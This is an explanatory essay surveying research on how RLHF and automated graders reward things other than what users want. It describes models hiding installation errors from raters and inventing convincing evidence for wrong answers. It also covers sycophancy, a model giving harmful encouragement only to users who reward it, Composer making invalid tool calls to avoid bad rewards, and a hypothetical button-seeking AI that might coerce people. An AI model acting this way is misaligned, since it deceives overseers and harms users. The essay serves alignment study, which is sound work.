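In the summary example, suppose the user gives accuracy a weight of 3 and polish a weight of 1. Summary A, which is plain but accurate, then has a true value of 3, and summary B, which is polished but inaccurate, has a true value of 1. A rater who has only skimmed the article gives each summary a 90% chance of being accurate, so the rater values A at 2.7 and B at 3.7 and picks B. The rater would pick A only if they thought B had less than about a 57% chance of being accurate. This rater uses the same weights as the user, and so cares about accuracy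 just as much. A rater with different priorities would add another source of error.

### A hand in front of a ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of evaluators lacking an observation they needed. They watched videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle because the evaluators couldn't judge depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

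*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when nobody adds the lines. In its model, the rater considers everything that could have produced the observations and judges by the average value of these possibilities. In one example, an assistant installs two software packages and the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has used a command that suppresses error messages. In that case, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried to install the second package. A rater who rarely suspects that errors were suppressed will prefer the clean log, so training will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

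A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message, so the rater assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

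They call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which a policy gets better judgments while raters overestimate it more on average. The second is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value and raters underestimate it less. They prove that when the policy raters judge best differs from the truly best policy, and neither is optimal by the other standard, the policy raters judge best must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. A policy can meet either definition by habit, without intending to deceive.

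Developers who knew what a rater believed could correct for it. If an evaluator praises the robot because the hand seems to hold the ball, the praise is evidence that people value grasping, and Lang and Forré suggest crediting it to grasping rather than to what the hand really did. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings did not show how much the rater disliked suppression. Nobody has a full list of the features that real raters think in. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to approximate those features, but their work is theoretical.

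### Agreeing with the user

A rater's judgment can also differ from the preference because raters may favor answers that agree with the user. This could lead a model to sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

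In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that agreed persuasively. The workers had no internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. When the misconception was hard, many probably couldn't tell which reply was true.

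Raters who prefer agreeable answers aren't always rewarding sycophancy, because sometimes the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model assess each user's claim as well as the answers. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral and interpersonal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The current evidence supports only the claim that some raters reward flattery, on some questions and under some instructions.

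*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that even a weak bias in raters' choices can change a model a great deal. Suppose that in 55% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, higher. Assume also that all agreeing answers have the same score, all correcting answers have the same lower score, and training finds the best trade-off between the score and the drift penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 / β). With β at 0.1, this is a factor of about 7.4, which would take a model from agreeing 20% of the time to 65%. If raters had preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same training would have cut agreement to about 3%.

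Much therefore depends on the direction of the bias for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

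Collecting more ratings would average out random mistakes but not shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that the usual check of whether raters agree with one another would miss it.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

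| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

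The reading result has a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model, which judged the answers, didn't see the passages. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and its judge couldn't recognize one, training could reward little except a persuasive argument. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, with a newer model, room to reason before answering, and full passages for both the model and its judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting its judge.

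They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that the judge's limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long text. If so, the experiment shows what happens when the judge is badly informed, but it gives little evidence of how common such judges are in practice.

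*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a shopping experiment that makes the lack of information explicit. A customer asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. Before RLHF, in 11.8% of cases where its information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, a model based on Llama 3 claimed that the product had it. It made the same claim in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature. After training for immediate user satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also asked the model separately what it believed. Its answers suggested that its beliefs were still largely accurate but that it had become less committed to reporting them.

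### When the rater can't check

Suppose an assistant fails to install a package that the user needs tomorrow, and the rater will see only a log that the assistant can edit. An assistant that pursues the user's preference reports the failure. One that pursues the rater's judgment hides the error if the rater trusts the log. But if it learns that the rater will try to run the package, it repairs the installation or admits that it failed.

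A good test would therefore change what the rater can see while keeping the user's needs the same. Only the assistant that pursues the preference would act the same way in both cases. The other assistant's behavior under close inspection would reveal little, because a model that understands its situation could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a rater's mistakes only where it expects nobody to notice, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

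The experiments on misled raters didn't include this test. They show that training rewards whatever the judge approves of and that models change accordingly, but a habit could produce the same change. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming model earned its reward by passing two simple tests, and the human evaluators also relied on simple tests, about 2.4 per program in a pilot study. A model that had only learned to write code for easy cases would pass both sets of tests without any notion of an evaluator. In the shopping experiment, the trained model also claimed the feature for 97.8% of the products that really had it, up from 87.5%. A habit of saying yes would explain most of this, but so would a plan to please customers who can't check, since none of the customers in the experiment could.

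Under Ngo and colleagues' stricter definition, a model has a goal only if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favors. A rise in approval doesn't show that a model does any of these. Not all sycophancy comes from raters, either. Sharma and colleagues found it in a model before its reinforcement learning began. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points by placing a profile of the user before the question, with no further training.

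### Better-informed raters

One reason to expect that a model could end up closer to the user's preference is that capable models already represent what people want. Ngo and colleagues note that a model trained to follow requests benefits from understanding the intentions behind them. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model can have such knowledge without using it. When they put a user's request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, the reward model behind Claude 2 picked more truthful answers, although its weights were the same. Training may mostly need to get a model to act on what it already knows about what users want. But a model that pursued the rater's judgment would find this knowledge just as useful, because it would need to know what the rater was looking for.

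The other reason is that developers can improve the judgment. Adding white lines stopped the robot hand from fooling its evaluators, and providing full passages led training to produce correct answers where it had produced empty persuasion. In the formula, better information brings each belief bᵢ closer to the fact fᵢ. If every belief matched its fact and the weights were right, J would equal V, and misleading the rater would bring no reward.

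Two problems would remain even with better ratings. Ngo and colleagues warn that when raters penalize the misbehavior they catch, training may favor subtler misbehavior that they miss. Also, training can't distinguish the human's preference from the rater's judgment if the two always agree. It would stop pushing the model to treat the judgment as the source of its reward, but it wouldn't push the model toward the preference either.

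## The button press or label

A label records a rater's action, which can depend on more than their opinion of the answers. In the summary example, the rater thinks B is better, but the database entry could still read "A is better" because their finger slipped or they forgot which summary was on the left.

Slips of this kind do limited damage. Suppose 62% of raters think B is better and one press in ten lands on the wrong button. B then gets 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 59.6% of the labels. The reward model still scores B higher, but the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from about 0.49 to 0.39.

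Presses that consistently lean one way are worse than random errors. A rater choosing between two answers that seem equally good may fall into a habit, such as taking the longer one. An annotator with a quota may do the same to save time, and one whose work a supervisor checks has a reason to choose what the supervisor would choose. Developers can remove some of the temptation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered its comparisons by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score those instead of quality.

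Other people, or the chatbot itself, can also influence the button press. A chatbot that ends each answer by asking for a thumbs-up may get more of them without improving anyone's opinion of its answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also mention users who might deliberately approve of harmful answers to steer the model toward them.

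### Paid comparisons and users' thumbs

Paid raters record a choice for every set of answers they are given, but a chatbot's user typically sees one answer and can ignore the buttons below it, as nearly everyone does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart ("Love") reaction to about 0.1% of its messages.

With so few presses, a reward model trained on them learns when people bother to press as well as what they like. In an invented example, 80% of users like a correct explanation and one in a thousand of those gives it a heart, so it gets hearts 0.08% of the time. Only 60% like a warm goodbye, but two in a thousand of those give it a heart, so it gets hearts 0.12% of the time and earns a higher reward. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. People often used hearts to close a conversation,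 and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Refusals tended not to get hearts, even when refusing was right.

The presses still carry some information. New users whose rate of heart presses was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

A thumbs-up also doesn't record how the user would have rated a different answer. This complicates the findings of *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a fantasy of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. Such conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share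 was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgments, and these users often expressed regret. The rating seems to reflect what the user believes at the time, so its value depends on when the user gives it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of behavior, they picked the answer that the reward model scored highest out of as many as 32. This didn't raise or lower the rate of the behavior much, though raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have suggested a stronger effect.

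Users and paid raters can respond to higher stakes in opposite ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the lean toward agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. The two groups also judged different conversations, so payment alone may not explain the difference.

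### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when its developers train it directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, can learn from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs neither pairs of answers nor a separate reward model. In each round, the simulated users rated the current model's answers.

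Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear it. When a flight booking failed, the model claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity then looked the same as before training.

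The remedies had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the total, helped little in the therapy setting. Having a second model veto harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead learned to nudge users away from booking.

These results depend on simulated users designed to approve of harmful answers. They show how training on such approval affects a model, but not how many real people would give it. It is also unclear whether the model was trying to get a thumbs-up. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Written reasoning can misstate what drives a model, but a habit triggered by certain descriptions of users would explain the behavior just as well as an attempt to get a thumbs-up.

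### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

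OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 1.0. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the honest answer wins when thumbs have less than 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins when they have more. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

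OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight. The user trial was also flawed because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to pass whether or not its answers had improved.

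In response to what it saw in early use, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

The episode is good evidence that a thumbs signal can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. It doesn't show how much the thumbs contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Sycophancy can also develop without any presses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each training stage of three open models. After learning from example answers alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference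 training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But that training used pairs of answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding users' thumbs to the reward.

### Hearts, goodbyes and broken tool calls

Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of presses. They trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to a reward model that predicted hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

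| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, up from 100. Much of it may come from a warmer tone, which was the most visible change. But the version with the highest weight had also learned to say goodbye, because goodbyes are common at the moment people press the heart. It said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still typing, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

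Developers have since taken different approaches. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because their users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end, they predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and used these predictions only for selecting training examples.

The software company Cursor, by contrast, trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unusually clear example of the difference between the label and the user's judgment. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file. At first, the training system discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because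 the failure would go unlabeled and bring no bad reward, even though the user was no better off. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer figured this out, but training could produce the behavior without the model figuring anything out. On hard tasks, honest attempts often received a bad reward and became less likely. Broken calls received no reward, so they became more likely by comparison.

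### A button the learner can see

None of these models saw anyone press a button just before its reward arrived. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes (2025) asks what would happen if one did. A person presses a physical button to deliver each reward, and the learner sees the press through a camera. Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. It has a model of the world for imagining plans and a value function, a learned estimate of how good each imagined situation is.

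When reward arrives, the learner has to work out what to credit for it. A visible press makes an easy target because it is conspicuous and comes reliably just before the reward. A simplified version of the update is

V(press) ← V(press) + α × (r − V(press))

Here V(press) is the value the learner assigns to seeing the button pressed, r is the reward that follows, and α sets how fast the learner updates that value. With r = 1, α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, three presses raise the value to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Byrnes expects a few presses to be enough, much as one excellent meal is enough to make a person plan to return to the restaurant.

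For this to work, the learner must already understand the world well and must experience real presses, since hearing about the button would not change its values. Any other source of reward, such as a drive to explore, has to be weak by comparison. The person also has to keep promises, because the plan is to offer presses in return for work. In Byrnes's example, the learner gets $100,000 and the promise of a press if it turns the money into $1 billion. The person waits a year before pressing the button, to check for lawbreaking.

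The learner would do the work only to get the button pressed. If it became able to get presses more easily, it might force or drug people into pressing, or build a robot to do it, and it would have reason to remove anyone who could interfere. Byrnes therefore calls the scheme a terrible plan. He analyzes it because others will be tempted to try it.

Yet the same learner might leave the wire behind the button alone. It may know that shorting the wire would deliver reward without a press, but it chooses between plans by their current values. Pressing the button has a value of 0.875, while shorting the wire, which has never preceded reward, may still have a value of 0. Byrnes compares this to understanding how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it. Shorting the wire would also ruin the button, which the learner values. If it shorted the wire once and received a reward of 1, the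 value of shorting would rise to 0.5, and it would want to do it again. The argument shows only that the learner won't necessarily want to bypass the button before it has tried doing so, because it is hard to predict what values a learned function will give to situations it has never met.

Cohen's learner would be more likely to try the wire, because its goal is reward itself and finding out where reward comes from would help it get more.

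### Hiding the button, and some objections

Developers could also hide the press from the AI. In a setup Byrnes describes, they pause the AI as it sends an email, read and score the message, and then resume the AI with the reward already delivered. To the AI, the reward arrives as it sends the email. It sees no press to credit, so it comes to value sending a good email. Byrnes still thinks this would fail, because the reviewers can reward only what looks good to them. The AI might come to value seeming to do the task, and might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid misbehaving.

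One commenter pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one, so a clever learner might remove its desire for presses or extend it to something strange. Byrnes replied that addicts have competing drives, which developers could switch off in the learner, and that a learner fixated on the wrong red button would soon find it unrewarding. The second reply works only if the learner gets to correct its mistake. It might not if it rewrote itself first, which Byrnes relies on security measures to prevent. Another commenter asked whether the learner, on reflection, would value only presses or also the events that lead up to them, such as a person walking toward the button. The worry is fair because this kind of learning passes some value back to earlier events.

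A third reader compared Byrnes's analysis with Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal. In Turner's example, a trainer rewards a robot right after it puts trash in the bin, and the robot comes to care about trash. The robot later avoids the reward button because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. Byrnes considers both arguments correct, since Turner denies that an AI must end up wanting the button pressed and Byrnes describes how to build one that does.

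Another commenter thought reward-seekers might be useful temporarily, since a model that cares only about its current episode has less reason to scheme for the long run. Byrnes had considered asking a button-seeking AI to devise a safer way of building AI, but the AI would get the same button press for a plan that merely convinced the person as for one that worked.

### The press a rater would have made

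Little of this mechanism carries over to language models in classic RLHF, where people mostly pressed the button earlier, in response to other answers. The weight update also attaches no value to events the model has observed. A language model is therefore closer to the AI with the hidden button, and Byrnes's argument gives no particular reason to expect it to want presses.

The model could still learn about the button press from text about how chatbots are trained. Its target would then have to be the hypothetical press a rater would have made on seeing the answer. Since no one is actually going to press a button, there would be none to seize.

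A model that pursued the button press could exploit its knowledge of how people press. Suppose a rater would think a short answer slightly better but, in a hurry, would click the longer one out of habit. This model would write the long answer, while a model that pursued the rater's judgment would write the short one. In most other cases, the two models would be hard to tell apart.

The press becomes less hypothetical when developers train on live feedback. A chatbot's user can press a button under the answer the model has just written, and a model whose goal was the press could ask for it. It could also adapt to the user. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves, and some chatbots store it.

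Without live feedback, a model that pursued the button press would write the same answers as one that pursued the reward model's output, except where the reward model mispredicts the press.

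## The reward model and other automated graders

A reward model predicts which answer a rater would choose, and it is often wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counseling chatbot trained against a reward model, which was fitted to about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward model still got more than one in five test pairs wrong. Some of these errors probably reflect disagreement among the psychologists, which no predictor could remove. The other errors matter more here, because training on the scores favors answers the reward model overrates.

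### Shortcuts in the scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't.

With more data, the network can use any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that raters choose longer answers more often, so length can stand in for quality.

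Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such shortcuts in five public reward models. They paired wrong answers to grade-school math problems with correct answers of similar length, and then with correct answers nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was longer. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the bias toward length, erred the other way and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

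Tone also affected the reward models' accuracy, which fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues also took questions that each reward model had gotten right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the network computed its score. This method worked fairly well for hedging and length. It failed for agreement with the user, because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that correcting one shortcut can push training toward others, and that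 sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace length.

### When more training makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues measured where training on a flawed score begins to do more harm than good. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the true preference. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels.

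In this setup the preference, the judgment and the label always agree, so the only possible mismatch is between the labels and the reward model's output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the mistakes real raters make.

They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of the logarithm that appears in the drift penalty. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, and the starting model's gold score is set to 0, these formulas fit the gold score R:

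Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how strongly the true score rises as the model is optimized against the proxy, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

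With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It would fall back to zero at d = 5, but only after some 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back at zero when d is 7.4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

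Random noise in the scores can't explain the downturn. Suppose the true score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the proxy score is their sum, and the noise has a third of the true score's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 points of true score on average, so the average true score keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the length readers want.

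Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more labels also helped. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same distance, so the larger one didn't exploit the proxy any faster. The drift penalty didn't improve the true score available at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also estimated that collecting fresh labels and refitting the reward model in k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final true score, if the coefficients stay the same.

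### What newer work has changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the turning point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, labelers compare M pairs, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true score can't exceed

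σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may do harm, so developers should let K grow only with that logarithm. More labels help slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule closely fitted the best achievable scores, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning.

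Baldo and colleagues trained policies using reward models learned from human preferences, then judged the results with outside benchmarks, one for counseling and one for creative writing. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 in counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt.

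Baldo and colleagues tried to teach the reward model about these tricks. They made about 15,000 new pairs from the counseling run, each comparing a good reply that used none of the known tricks with a reply that used at least one, and trained a new reward model on the old and new data together. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against it found mostly different tricks, and the policy's benchmark score rose and then fell as before.

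Monitoring the policy during training did help. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of answers and could write a penalty for a pattern that the reward model seemed to favor. A second language model then applied the penalties to every answer. In counseling, the average benchmark score late in training was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. The benchmark's judge is also a language model, so this is one automated grader checking another, but two other judge models also scored the penalized version higher.

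### A habit or a target

All of this can happen without the model caring about its score, since a word like "galactic" can spread as a habit. Gao and colleagues did not study policies that actively manipulate the proxy, because they considered their models too weak to do so. They warn that their formulas may stop holding once models are strong enough.

A model that pursued the reward model's output would write "galactic" too, as long as it had learned that the word raises the score, but one that pursued the rater's button press would drop the word as soon as it learned that readers were tired of it.

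A model needs to know something about a particular reward model's errors to aim at its output. It can learn from published research that reward models favor flattery or confident answers. But nobody had published that this reward model gave galactic stories high scores, so the model could have learned that only through training, where the reward is never an input.

The writing prompts in Baldo and colleagues' study came from a Reddit forum, and the share of the policy's reasoning that named the forum grew from 1% to 59%. The model may have been working out whose taste it had to meet. But a phrase can also become more common in the reasoning simply because it tends to come before well-scored stories.

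### A text between the intention and the score

Many developers now replace or supplement the reward model with a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight.

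Suppose a rubric for the article summary has three criteria: it states the main finding (5), it reads smoothly (2), and it contains a false claim (−3, so a summary without one earns 3 points). The plain, accurate summary A scores (5 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. The polished summary B, which contains a false claim, scores (5 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.7. If the grader overlooks the false claim, B scores 1.0. B also scores 1.0, even with a perfect grader, if the rubric's writer forgot to include the criterion about false claims.

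The rubric adds a written specification between what the user wants and the score. Errors can enter if the rubric doesn't express what the user wants or if the grader fails to apply it.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the grader's failures on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the same answers against the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the weighted share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common error was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one.

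Training with a stronger grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. Language-model judges that used the rubric favored the trained model, while judges that graded without it favored the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, which encourages a model to put more in.

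Language models can also write the rubrics, and *RubricArmor* (2026) gives cases where a poor answer earned full reward because the generated rubric lacked a factual check or left a definition vague. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best and narrowed the gap between the training grader and a stronger one. A model pursuing the score would then have reason to satisfy the whole rubric, since it couldn't know which criteria would count, but it would still have no reason to do anything that isn't in the full rubric.

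The same text can also produce different rewards with different graders. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models chose between answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma still gave sycophancy a positive weight, while the weight was near zero for Qwen's choices and negative for GPT-OSS's. The reward model was a weighted list of readable criteria, so anyone could see the unwanted weight and correct it.

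With a rubric grader, a reward-seeker could be pursuing the actual preference, the rubric's text, the grader's output or the stored number. People may have written the rubric, but no one rates the answers or presses a button. If a criterion requires two things, a model that pursued the text would include both. A model that pursued the grader's output would leave one out if including it took effort and the model expected the grader to accept the answer anyway.

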